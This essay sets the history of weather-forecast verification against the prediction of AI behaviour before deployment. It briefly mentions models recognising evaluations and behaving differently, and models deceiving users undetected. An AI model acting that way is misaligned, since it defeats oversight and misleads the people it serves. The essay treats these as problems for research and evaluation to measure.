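# What the history of weather forecasting suggests for AI alignment research

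## What weather forecasters and alignment researchers try to predict

Weather forecasters predict the state of the atmosphere at a particular place and time. In the mid-nineteenth century, they worked from sayings, rules of thumb and a few instruments. Weather services now compute their forecasts from the laws of physics, or with programs trained on past weather, and score them every day. AI alignment, a much younger field, is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A system is misaligned when its behaviour or aims depart from those intentions, for example when it deceives a user about what it has done.

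Alignment researchers need forecasts too, because a developer has to decide whether to release a system before anyone has seen how it behaves with its users. Meteorologists have more than a century of experience predicting a complicated system, and they kept records of their accuracy.

### Two prediction problems

A weather forecaster starts with the air's current temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, measured in as many places as instruments reach, and uses them to predict the same conditions for tomorrow. The next day, anyone can compare the forecast with new readings to see how far off it was.

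Alignment researchers study models, which in this field are large programs that have learned from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, explains how developers make them. Data pass through layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows. Developers often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They then test its behaviour or ability in evaluations, usually before release. Deployment is the use of the model by real users, inside or outside the company that made it. Researchers try to predict how the model will behave in deployment from its training and evaluations.

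Evaluations are currently the main forecast, and often a poor one. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) likewise describes performance that changes or collapses once a system is used for real work.

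*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company OpenAI, gives three reasons why test results may not match a model's behaviour in ordinary use. A set of tests covers only some of the uses that could bring out misbehaviour. Evaluators pick or write questions to provoke failures, so the share of bad answers in the test is a poor guide to the share in ordinary use. A model also sometimes recognises a test and behaves differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Meteorologists have had the problem of poor coverage too, as their daily maps in the early twentieth century had no observations from the sea. They have not had to deal with evaluation awareness, because the air behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

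Predicting AI systems' behaviour from tests would still be difficult even if no model ever recognised a test. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an AI system's behaviour in one setting only partly determines its behaviour in another. The proof assumes a competent system that picks whatever action looks best according to its internal picture of the world.

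Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose outcome also depends on their blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works in the patients it has seen. Suppose new patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. They describe two internal models that fit all the earlier observations equally well. Under one, B now works in 80% of cases and A in 20%, while under the other, A works in 80% and B in 40%. An observer who has watched only the earlier patients cannot tell which model the AI has, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

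An observer can still sometimes rule out a decision if the new condition was already common among the cases observed. A researcher who can inspect the training data or the weights also has more evidence than behaviour alone. But weather forecasting differs because the equations of motion and heat hold even in a storm unlike any on record.

### Baselines and skill

Meteorologists routinely compare forecasts with what happened, a practice they call verification, and they choose the score in advance. *Forecast verification*, a reference site from a working group of the World Meteorological Organization, uses a made-up example to show why counting correct forecasts is not enough. In a year of 365 daily forecasts, it rains on 105 days. The forecaster predicts rain on 120 days and is right on 82 of them, which leaves 38 false alarms and 23 missed days of rain. With these 61 errors, 83% of the forecasts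 are correct.

Now take somebody who knows nothing about meteorology and says "no rain" every day. This person is right on 260 days, or 71%. A forecast of this kind, which needs no expertise, is a baseline. Two baselines matter most in weather forecasting:

- Climatology is the forecast made from the base rate, meaning how often the event happens overall. Here the base rate is 105 days in 365, or 29%. A yes-or-no forecaster who knows only this should always say "no rain".
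- Persistence predicts no change from the present state. If it rained today, it will rain tomorrow.

Skill is the improvement over a baseline, as distinct from raw accuracy. In its general form it is the forecast's gain over the baseline divided by the gain that a perfect forecast would make. If the score counts errors, a perfect forecast scores zero, and the formula becomes simple:

skill = 1 − (forecast's score ÷ baseline's score)

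The forecaster made 61 errors and "no rain" made 105, so the skill is 1 − 61/105, or 0.42, which means the forecaster made 42% fewer errors than the baseline. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who does no better than the baseline has a skill of 0. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a lesson for trainee forecasters, points out that one might as well use the baseline when skill is negative.

The answer depends on the baseline. The example does not give the order of the days, but if the 105 rainy days came in 40 separate spells, persistence would be wrong once when each spell began and once when it ended. It would make about 80 errors, and the forecaster's skill would drop to 0.24. If the same rain came in 20 longer spells, persistence would make only about 40 errors, and the same forecasts would have a skill of about −0.5. For this reason, according to *Climatology, persistence, and their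 linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists generally agree that the baseline should be the more accurate of the naive methods. A weighted mixture of the two is more accurate than either, so it is a harder standard still.

These ideas carry over to AI with little change. Williams and colleagues test their forecasts against a persistence forecast, which they call a "previous-rate baseline". It predicts that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last one. Baselines matter even more for rare events. If a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 10,000, a forecast that it never deceives is right 99.99% of the time but useless to anyone worried about deception.

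Two more terms describe probability forecasts. Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain are wet. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate days when rain is likely from days when it is not. Somebody who said "29%" every day of the example year would have perfect calibration and no resolution. Meteorologists commonly score probability forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and what happened.

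*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes making the prediction of AI performance and safety a separate research field, illustrates what resolution would mean for AI with six hypothetical self-driving systems. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's depends on fog. Predicting two more requires both facts, and the last two follow no simple pattern. The average is only a base rate, so it gives little help to a passenger about to cross a mountain pass in fog. The passenger needs a forecast for that trip, and only some of the six systems allow one.

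### Rules, laws and verification

The history of weather forecasting includes three developments that can each exist without the others: rules drawn from experience, models built on known laws, and routine verification. People sometimes combine all three when they sum up that history as a move "from folklore to physics".

Forecasters can use a rule drawn from experience, such as the saying that a red sky at night means a fine day will follow, without knowing why it works. The American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe wrote in 1901 that the predictions of his time were generalisations of this sort and used physical theory only superficially. Some of these rules are quite good, such as persistence, the assumption that the weather will stay the same. A model built on known laws uses equations that hold everywhere to compute what will follow from today's conditions, but its forecast can still fail.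 Lewis Fry Richardson published the first such calculation in 1922, and his forecast was badly wrong even though the physics was sound.

Verification requires only a record of the forecasts and a record of the weather, so a method can score well even if nobody derived it from physics. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) describes weather models that learn from large datasets instead of solving the physical equations. These models have improved the standard verification scores, but meteorologists often question how realistic the models' forecasts are.

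Alignment research has plenty of rules drawn from experience, and some researchers are trying to make them more general. *Using profiles of cognitive capability* proposes measuring the abilities behind a system's performance and comparing them with what a new task demands. In much the same way, one can predict without any theory of muscles that an athlete who clears two metres will fail at three. Researchers also have candidate laws, but none is as well established as the equations of motion.

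Outsiders rarely seem to verify alignment research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to make the system fail. The sample is small, so the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone. Navaie was also asking whether anybody had checked the papers' central claims, which is broader than scoring forecasts. Still, a field that seldom checks its central claims probably doesn't score its forecasts routinely.

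Navaie's main argument is that while most AI research shows that a system can do something, alignment research has to show that a system will not do certain things, even when users, new conditions or the system itself push towards them. On this view, a test score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. This requirement also makes verification harder. The rain forecaster in the example had 105 wet days in one year to learn from, while a researcher who wants to rule out a catastrophe hopes never to observe one.

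### A field without a paradigm

Some researchers describe alignment as "pre-paradigmatic". The word comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used "paradigm" for the assumptions that members of a mature science share about which theories to use, which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from a research group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, applies the term to alignment in this sense. Researchers roughly agree on the problems, but there is no general agreement on the concepts, theories and methods for solving them.

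Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment, made a stronger complaint in 2023. He argued that AI used to be a science because its researchers were trying to develop a working theory of cognition. They failed, and the field moved on. AI engineers now train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, and they can succeed without understanding minds at all.

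Soares thinks the lack of a science of minds makes alignment much harder, partly because regulators couldn't tell a real solution from a false one. As evidence of understanding, Soares mostly asks for predictions. Researchers should be able to identify strange failures before trial and error reveals them, and several teams should have competing models of how AI systems will think as they grow. Even then, Soares warns, a new theory would have to work the first time an AI system had a real opportunity to betray its makers, and theories of complicated systems often fail on their first real try. Weather forecasters never had to meet that condition because, although their mistakes could lead to deaths, they could make another forecast the next day.

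One reader replied that this was like saying "aerodynamics used to be a science until people started building planes", because finally having working systems to study should not make a subject less scientific. The same reader added that a definition of science broad enough to include chemistry, which is also untidy, would have to include AI. A defender of Soares answered that untidiness was irrelevant, because chemists can predict and explain what particular substances do. The defender considered machine learning closer to "ancient culinary arts and medicine", with a few recent rules of thumb.

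The reply about aeroplanes is right that working systems are an opportunity for science, but it does not show that anyone has taken that opportunity yet. The defender's test, whether researchers can predict what a particular system will do, seems better.

People also disagree about whether passing that test requires knowledge of a model's inner workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the computations inside trained networks, calls accurate prediction in new situations "difficult (arguably impossible)" without such knowledge. Another of Soares's readers thought that conclusion too hasty, since there might be a theory of a system's large-scale properties that did not depend on every underlying detail. Meteorology, for example, predicts pressure and wind without tracking individual molecules. But nobody has yet shown that trained networks have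 quantities as convenient for prediction as pressure.

### Earlier uses of the comparison

Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, also draws lessons from the history of weather forecasting, but for governments that hope to speed up science with AI. Yang compares how five countries adopted computer forecasting after the Second World War and attributes the differences to computing power, institutions and talent. Sweden, the United States, Japan and Canada each began regular computer forecasts in the year they acquired a dedicated machine, between 1954 and 1963. Britain bought its machine in 1959 but did not begin until 1965, under a new director who pushed the change through.

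In 2014, Vipul Naik examined the history of weather forecasting for lessons that other kinds of forecasters could use. Naik described three difficulties for meteorologists: understanding how the air behaves (theory), observing enough of it (measurement), and finishing the arithmetic in time (computation). Naik also compared forecasting methods with two simple baselines, climatology and persistence. Climatology is usually the more accurate of the two at a range of a week or more, while persistence is more accurate in some places over a day or two. According to Naik, no forecasting method consistently beat both baselines until the end of the nineteenth century.

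## Forecasts from rules of thumb: FitzRoy's daily forecasts and Finley's tornado predictions

### A saying that works

People have long taken a red evening sky as a sign of fine weather to come. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Before Weather Was a Science* (2019), Jesus mentions the idea in the Gospel of Matthew. The rule works in the middle latitudes because weather there mostly moves from west to east. A red sunset is visible only if the air to the west is fairly clear, and that clear air usually arrives overnight.

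Someone who knows this reason can also tell where the saying will fail. In the tropics, weather mostly moves westward, so a red sunset there shows weather that has already passed.

### FitzRoy's warnings and forecasts

Robert FitzRoy based a national forecasting service on the same eastward drift. He was a naval officer who had commanded the *Beagle* on Charles Darwin's voyage and now ran a small meteorological department at the Board of Trade, the British ministry responsible for shipping. In 1859 a storm drove the *Royal Charter* ashore on the Welsh island of Anglesey, and nearly everyone on board died. FitzRoy investigated the wreck and concluded that a warning system could have prevented it. The government allowed him to set one up the following year.

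FitzRoy relied on the electric telegraph, which could carry news of a storm faster than the storm moved. Clerks at 13 coastal telegraph stations read the instruments as part of their ordinary work and sent the results to London. If FitzRoy expected a gale, he telegraphed the ports, where people hoisted a drum or a cone on a mast for ships to see. He sent his first warning on 6 February 1861, according to The Independent. In August he added daily forecasts for the newspapers, although the government had authorised only storm warnings. The BBC's *The birth of the weather forecast* includes the forecast in *The Times* for 1 August, which has London at 62°F and clear, and Liverpool at 61°F and very cloudy.

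In *Forecasts of Weather*, FitzRoy described the air over Britain as broad currents from the north and south that flowed past one another, with eddies along their edges, while the whole mass drifted east. He judged which current was over each station from the pressure, temperature and wind there, and then estimated what would move in over the next two days. He had rules for reading a barometer but no equations, and he did not routinely draw a weather map. Some of his beliefs were wrong. For example, he thought that no cyclone lasted more than four days, and that people who reported longer ones had mistaken several storms for one.

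After an early success, FitzRoy boasted to *The Times* that his office had predicted a gale "with as much certainty as an eclipse". In *Forecasts of Weather* he claimed only "a fair average probability", and he admitted that some warnings had come too late and others had seemed unnecessary. He partly blamed telegraph offices that closed at night and on Sundays. He also blamed verification by another branch of the Board of Trade, which kept its own record of what followed each warning. He complained that this had made him slower to act, because he might add to a list of useless warnings.

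### The inquiry of 1866

FitzRoy took his own life in April 1865, and a committee of three then examined his department. The committee's chairman, Francis Galton, had published weather maps and later became famous for his work in statistics. He was not a neutral judge. In *Memories of My Life*, he recalled that FitzRoy's publications "failed in scientific solidity" and that he had attacked some of them.

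The committee objected that the department had neglected its original job, which was to collect observations at sea. It saw no value in the daily forecasts. It thought the storm warnings were right often enough about the force of the wind to be of some use, though not about its direction. It also complained that nobody had properly defined or tested the rules behind them. Galton tried to reconstruct these rules, and then calculated what would happen if a forecast depended on three of them, each correct 80% of the time:

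0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

This calculation, which makes the forecast barely better than a coin toss, assumes that the rules fail independently and that a single failure spoils the forecast. But forecasters often use several signs to support the same conclusion. If a falling barometer and a shift of wind both point to a gale, a gale is more likely than if only the barometer had fallen.

The committee recommended ending the daily forecasts and continuing the storm warnings. *Robert FitzRoy*, a history page from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, states that the committee called for an end to all forecasting. But according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the minister in charge, Stafford Northcote, explained in July 1866 that the committee wanted the office to keep predicting storms, but not the storms' direction.

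The last daily forecast appeared on 28 May 1866. In December the storm warnings stopped too, against the committee's advice. The Board of Trade was handing the work to a new group of scientists chosen by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science. According to Northcote in Hansard, the Society would not continue the signals because they rested on "a mere hypothetical basis". Merchants in several ports petitioned the Board, and Northcote confirmed that all of them regretted the loss. In June 1867 the scientists still declined to issue warnings, though according to a minister quoted in Hansard, they hoped to work out rules for doing so "sooner or later".

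The scientists gave way in stages. From the end of 1867 ports could hoist the drum again, but it now meant only that there was a disturbance somewhere that might arrive. In 1870 William Sykes, a member of Parliament, asked how many of the signals had come true. According to Hansard, the reply was that the scientists had sent 55 since October, but that the drum "does not imply any prophecy of wind or weather", and the answer was much the same when his question came up again in 1871. The scientists also avoided having to score their signals by refusing to call them predictions.

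Warnings of expected gales returned in 1874, and public forecasts in April 1879. In 1887 Robert Scott, the head of the office, said that its forecasting principles were still mainly FitzRoy's. Two decades of research had not produced a theory to replace them. The Royal Society had treated the lack of a theory as a reason to stop, while Galton's committee, though hostile, had wanted somebody to test the rules. An alignment researcher who finds a warning sign that nobody can explain can likewise set it aside or test it, and testing it seems better.

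### How often the warnings were right

Galton's committee did have some figures for the storm warnings. Observers along the coast, many of them coastguards, recorded the wind for 72 hours after each warning. The committee counted each observer's station separately. If FitzRoy warned a stretch of coast with nine stations and a gale reached only one of them, he had one success and eight failures, a score of 11%. If the committee had treated that coast as a single area, as forecasters would today, it would have counted the warning as correct.

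The choice of count makes a large difference. For December 1863, 236 of 387 warnings (61%) were correct when counted by station, and 68 of 76 (89%) when counted by area.

FitzRoy had protested about this way of counting, with some justification. The stations were on land, often in sheltered places, so they could miss a gale a few miles out at sea. But gales are common in Britain in December, and one could easily arrive within three days by chance, so some warnings were probably counted as correct because of a different storm.

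Neither figure measures skill, because neither is compared with a baseline. Warnings issued at random that month would also have been right quite often. The percentages also leave out the gales that arrived without a warning. FitzRoy's rules could therefore have been very good or only slightly better than guessing. American meteorologists encountered a much clearer case of this problem 20 years later.

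### Finley's tornado predictions

John Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which ran the country's weather service at the time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs the experiment he carried out from March to May 1884. Twice a day, Finley studied the latest weather map and declared conditions in each of 18 districts favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Most of the forecasts covered the next eight hours. Finley scored "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none, with these results:

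| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published the percentage of correct forecasts, which was very high:

(28 + 2,680) ÷ 2,803 = 96.6%

Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert objected that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right on 2,752 of 2,803 occasions, or 98.2%. Finley made 95 errors and this baseline makes 51, so the usual formula gives him a skill of 1 − 95/51, or −0.86, where zero means no better than the baseline.

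But Finley plainly knew something about tornadoes. One occurred after 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and only 0.9% of the others, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely when he gave a warning. The percentage of correct forecasts does not show this because it treats all errors alike. If Finley had replaced all 100 of his warnings with forecasts of "no tornado", he would have lost 28 correct forecasts and gained 72, so his accuracy would have risen even though he warned nobody. Any forecaster whose warnings come true less than half the time can raise this score by giving no warnings.

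Most people would want to hear about a 28% chance of a tornado. Murphy credits a writer named Nichols with making the general point in 1890 that more serious events justify warnings at lower probabilities.

The percentage of correct forecasts also changed little when Finley's performance did. He reported his results in four batches, and the percentage stayed between 94% and 99% in all of them, while the share of his tornado warnings that came true ranged from 14% to 80%.

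### Two better scores

Gilbert's remedy was to leave out the 2,680 occasions when Finley predicted no tornado and none came, since most of those were easy. That leaves 123 occasions with a tornado, a warning or both, and Finley was right on 28 of them:

28 ÷ (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228

Some of the 28 hits could still have been luck. Somebody who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions would expect to hit 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803, or about 1.8 tornadoes. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from both parts of the fraction:

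(28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8) = 0.216

He attributed the hits beyond those expected from luck to "skill in inference", which may be the first use of the word "skill" in forecast verification.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different score that November. Imagine that an infallible forecaster made some fraction of the forecasts and somebody guessing at random made the rest. Peirce wanted to know the infallible forecaster's share. The guesser says "tornado" equally often whether or not one is coming. The guesser's contribution therefore cancels out if one takes the share of tornadoes that had a warning and subtracts the share of quiet occasions that had a false alarm:

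28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Finley's results are what one would expect if an infallible forecaster had made 52% of his forecasts. Peirce's score and Gilbert's corrected score both give zero to anyone who always predicts "tornado" or always predicts "no tornado".

The two scores are far apart because they treat false alarms differently. Peirce's score divides the number of false alarms by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so each one lowers the score very little. If Finley had given 200 more false alarms, Peirce's score would have fallen only to 0.45, while Gilbert's would have dropped to 0.07. *Forecast verification* therefore suggests that Peirce's score may be more useful for events that are not so rare. Someone who minds a missed tornado far more than a false alarm might still prefer Peirce's score.

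The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that any single number could express the worth of a forecast and recommended publishing detailed tables instead. That seems right, since a reader who has the four numbers in Finley's table can work out any of these scores. Meteorologists paid little attention to the debate afterwards. According to Murphy, they reinvented Gilbert's first score in 1949 and again in the 1970s, each time under a new name.

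Alignment researchers could easily repeat Finley's mistake, even when the failures they are predicting are not very rare. On one recent benchmark for predicting misalignment from training data, always answering "no" scores about 78%. Finley's forecasts were all yes or no, and meteorologists later developed the separate scores that probability forecasts need.

### Outcomes that anyone could see

FitzRoy and Finley both found out quickly whether they were right. FitzRoy's warnings covered three days, and most of Finley's forecasts covered eight hours. Other people could also check the forecasts. Coastguards kept records that FitzRoy did not control, and Gilbert needed only the figures Finley had printed.

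People could still disagree about what counted as a success. Finley accepted a "tornado" forecast as correct only if the path of a funnel cloud lay clearly inside the district. When a critic named Curtis checked the forecasts for June 1885, they scored 0.21 on Gilbert's first measure, but 0.40 if a tornado in a neighbouring district also counted. The dispute over FitzRoy's nine stations was much the same. Finley also considered his network of more than 800 reporting stations too sparse to cover the territory, so he may have recorded some correct warnings as false alarms.

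Alignment researchers often have a harder time finding out what happened. When a model successfully deceives a user, the user doesn't know to report it, and outsiders rarely see the conversations where this might have happened. Some of the failures researchers want to predict may also be years away. Missing reports make predictions that a model will behave well look more accurate than they are, because every unnoticed deception counts as a correct forecast.

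## Forecasts from physics: Richardson's failed calculation and the first computer forecasts

### Observe the air, then compute

FitzRoy and Finley predicted weather from signs that had preceded similar weather in the past. By about 1890 Cleveland Abbe had seen that forecasters might instead use the laws that govern the air, which physicists already knew. According to *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007), Abbe described meteorology as "essentially the application of hydrodynamics and thermodynamics to the atmosphere". He hoped somebody would find a way to solve the equations with charts, algebra or arithmetic.

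The Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes turned this hope into a programme in 1904. He argued that forecasters need to know, accurately enough, the air's present state and the laws by which one state develops into the next. He described the state with seven quantities: pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the wind's speed in three directions. He listed the seven equations needed to determine them, but mistakenly included the second law of thermodynamics where he needed an equation to keep track of water. He could not solve the equations numerically, so he proposed to derive each new weather map from the last one by graphical methods.

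Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who joined the Meteorological Office in 1913, decided to calculate a forecast from physics. His colleagues searched an index of old weather maps for one that resembled the current map, then assumed that the weather would develop as it had then. Richardson doubted that the atmosphere repeated itself closely enough for this to work. He pointed out that astronomers predict the positions of the planets very accurately without searching for an earlier night when the sky looked the same. His objection held for most of a century, until computers could learn from decades of past weather.

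### Richardson's calculation for 20 May 1910

Richardson wanted a worked example for his book, so he used the most complete set of observations he could find. They described the air over Europe at 7 a.m. on 20 May 1910, and Bjerknes had already mapped them.

He divided the map into cells, like the squares of a chessboard, and tabulated the pressure and wind in each cell at several heights. The equations relate the speed at which a quantity changes to its slope, meaning how steeply it varies from place to place. Richardson estimated each slope from the neighbouring cells:

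slope ≈ (value in the next cell − value in the previous cell) ÷ distance between them

This turns the equations into arithmetic. They give the rate at which pressure and wind change in each cell, and multiplying that rate by a length of time gives the amount to add to the current values. A forecaster can repeat the calculation from the new values as many times as necessary. Richardson completed a single six-hour step for two points in central Europe. The work took him six weeks, according to Morone and Gillis's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*. He did it in France during the First World War, while serving with an ambulance unit.

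Richardson used the conservation of mass to predict the pressure at the ground. This pressure is the weight of the column of air above, so it rises when more air flows into the column than flows out. He added up the inflow and outflow at each height and found that the pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours, but the measured pressure hardly changed. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,000 hPa, so the predicted rise would have made the air overhead about a seventh heavier.

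### Why the forecast failed

The Austrian meteorologist Max Margules had warned in 1904 that this way of predicting pressure would not work, because nobody could measure the wind accurately enough. He concluded that weather forecasting was immoral and bad for a meteorologist's character. Lynch (2004), in *Richardson's Forecast*, illustrates the difficulty with a square of land 15 km across. If the wind blows in on the western side 1 metre per second faster than it blows out on the eastern side, the column above the square gains 1/15,000 of its air every second, because the square is 15,000 metres wide. After 15,000 seconds, or a little over four hours, the pressure would double.

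Richardson's impossible rise was about a tenth as fast, so over this square an error of 0.1 metres per second in the difference between the two winds would produce it. Over a wider area, the error would have to be proportionally larger.

Real air does not pile up like this, because when pressure rises in one place, air flows out again, overshoots and returns. Meteorologists call these rapid oscillations gravity waves. They are normally small because winds and pressures are close to balance. But if the observed winds contain errors, the starting data are out of balance, and from those data the equations correctly predict large gravity waves that were never in the real air. Richardson calculated the rate of change at one instant of such a wave and assumed that rate would continue for six hours. This made the result worse, although Lynch considers the imbalance the root cause.

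Lynch tested this diagnosis by programming a computer to follow Richardson's method, with the same equations and grid and only minor physical processes left out. Using Richardson's data, the program calculated a pressure rise of 145.4 hPa, almost exactly his figure. Lynch then filtered the rapid oscillations out of the starting data and ran the program again, and it calculated a fall of 0.9 hPa. Since Lynch changed only the starting data, the experiment is strong evidence that the data caused Richardson's error. It is weaker evidence that Richardson could have made useful forecasts, because the barometer was nearly steady that day and persistence, the forecast of no change, would have done just as well.

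In *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922), Richardson himself traced the "glaring error" to the winds he had started with. He outlined five ways of smoothing the data, one of which closely resembles a modern filter. He later wrote, in a note for a second edition reproduced in Lynch's *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*, that the equation for the conservation of mass had to be dropped from the method. This went too far, since most computer forecasts now use that equation with balanced starting data.

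Reviewers were generally kind about the book, but few scientists followed Richardson, because his one example had failed badly and the method needed an impossible amount of arithmetic. He estimated that 64,000 people with slide rules and tables could keep pace with the weather, while Lynch puts the number at about a million. In 1908 Felix Exner of Vienna had already published a realistic forecast using a drastically simplified theory, in which a steady westerly wind carried the pressure pattern along. Richardson gave Exner's forecast one sentence in his book, but the first successful computer forecasts also depended on simplifying the physics.

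### The four ENIAC forecasts

By the 1940s meteorologists had much better observations of the upper air. From 1894 American observers had sent up instruments on box kites, which reached about 1.5 km and could not fly in bad weather. The United States never had more than six kite stations, according to Shuman's *Numerical Weather Prediction* (1977). Balloons that radioed their readings to the ground replaced kites and aeroplanes around the time of the Second World War. Mathematicians had also discovered that calculations like Richardson's become unstable if the time steps are too long, and that faster waves require shorter steps.

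John von Neumann, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, thought weather forecasting was an ideal problem for the new electronic computers. In 1946 he got money from the US Navy for a meteorology project, and he later persuaded the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead it. The group first planned to use equations much like Richardson's, but gravity waves travel so fast that the computer would have needed many short time steps, and the forecast would still have depended on small differences between badly measured winds. Charney solved both problems by simplifying the equations so that they no longer had gravity waves as solutions. Even the simplified equations were too much work for the only computer available.

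So the group simplified again. They treated the atmosphere as a single layer, represented by the air about 5.5 km up, where the pressure is 500 hPa and half of the atmosphere's mass lies below. For this layer they used one equation, which meteorologists call the barotropic vorticity equation:

d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

Here ζ (zeta) is the air's spin around a vertical axis, measured relative to the ground, and f is the spin it has because the Earth is turning. According to the equation, each parcel of air keeps the same total spin, ζ + f, as it travels. In the northern hemisphere f increases towards the pole, so ζ falls as air moves north and rises as it moves south. The winds carry the spin to new places, which in turn changes the winds. The equation leaves out temperature, moisture and everything that depends on height, and hardly anyone expected it to produce accurate forecasts.

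Five meteorologists arrived at an army laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland, on 5 March 1950 to use ENIAC, a computer that had 18,000 valves and usually broke down every few hours. Klara Dan von Neumann programmed the forecasts and taught the scientists to program, according to *The Development and Success of NCEP's Global Forecast System* (White, Yang and Tallapragada, 2018). The team read the starting values off hand-drawn charts for each of the 304 points in a 19-by-16 grid. The points were 736 km apart at the North Pole and somewhat closer together further south. At each time step, the computer calculated how the winds would move the air's spin, and from that how the pressure pattern would change.

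ENIAC could hold only about ten numbers in its working memory, so the team had to punch intermediate results onto cards and feed them back in. They used about 100,000 cards in 33 days and nights. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours, so they could just keep up with the weather. Charney considered this "purely a technological problem", and two years later a computer in Princeton repeated the forecast in five minutes.

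The team made four forecasts, all for days in early 1949, and compared them with the real weather maps by eye. They described the 5 January forecast as "uniformly poor", because it moved the main storm too slowly and got its shape wrong. Charney thought the 31 January forecast was "surprisingly good". He sent the results to Richardson, who asked his wife, Dorothy, to judge each forecast against a map that assumed no change. She thought the computer forecasts were slightly better on average, but clearly better only for 31 January. Richardson still called the work "an enormous scientific advance" on his own result.

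### Two scores that disagree

Nobody had scored the forecasts objectively until Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, ran them again. Lynch used the same method, but took the starting and final maps from a modern reconstruction of past weather. The repeated forecasts resembled the originals closely, including the storm that moved too slowly. Lynch then compared them with persistence, using two scores for which lower is better:

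| Forecast from (1949) | Root-mean-square error: computer | Root-mean-square error: persistence | S1: computer | S1: persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 113 m | 95 m | 61 | 62 |
| 30 January | 99 m | 115 m | 46 | 63 |
| 31 January | 93 m | 89 m | 46 | 58 |
| 13 February | 82 m | 81 m | 39 | 50 |

The errors are in metres because the maps showed the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hPa. Low heights on these maps correspond to low pressure. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error across the points on the map. By this measure, persistence had the smaller error in three cases out of four, although the last case was nearly a tie.

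Sidney Teweles and Hermann Wobus introduced the S1 score in 1954. It measures errors in the slopes between points instead of errors in the heights themselves. Hirano (1988), in *S1 Score Verification October 1975-December 1987*, gives the formula, which in words is:

S1 = 100 × total error in the slopes ÷ total of the forecast or observed slopes, taking whichever is larger each time

Slopes matter because they drive the wind and their pattern shows where the storms are. By this score, the computer's forecasts beat persistence comfortably in three cases and barely in the fourth.

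An invented example with three places in a row shows how the scores can disagree:

| | Place A | Place B | Place C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual height | 5,400 m | 5,500 m | 5,600 m |
| Computer forecast | 5,460 m | 5,560 m | 5,660 m |
| Persistence | 5,450 m | 5,450 m | 5,650 m |

The computer forecast is 60 metres too high everywhere, so its root-mean-square error is 60 metres. Persistence is either 50 metres too high or 50 metres too low at each point, so its error is lower, at 50 metres. But the computer forecast has both slopes exactly right, with a rise of 100 metres each time, so its S1 score is 0. Persistence has no rise and then a rise of 200 metres. Its slope errors add up to 200, and the larger of the forecast and actual slopes in each pair add up to 300, which gives an S1 score of 67.

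Something similar happened with the ENIAC forecasts. Each was between 31 and 56 metres too high or too low on average, while persistence was never off by more than 20 metres on average. Subtracting the square of the average error from the square of the total error, and taking the square root, removes this part of the error. For 13 February, the computer's error falls from 82 to √(82² − 39²), or 72 metres, while persistence stays at 81. After the same correction to all four cases, the computer's error is smaller than that of persistence in the second and fourth, larger in the first and about the same in the third.

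The forecasters could not have made this correction in advance, because three of the forecasts were too high and one was too low. Persistence was therefore the better choice in most of these cases for someone who needed the actual heights, but the computer was better for someone who wanted to know the winds or the position of a storm. The forecast for 31 January, which both Charney and Dorothy Richardson picked out, was slightly worse than persistence on root-mean-square error and clearly better on S1, so they were probably judging the pattern too.

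Lynch reported both scores, not just the more flattering one, and S1 had been in use for half a century by then. But S1 also has faults. Hirano notes that it depends on the season, the choice of points and how smooth the forecast map is, so a model may score better merely because its maps have less detail.

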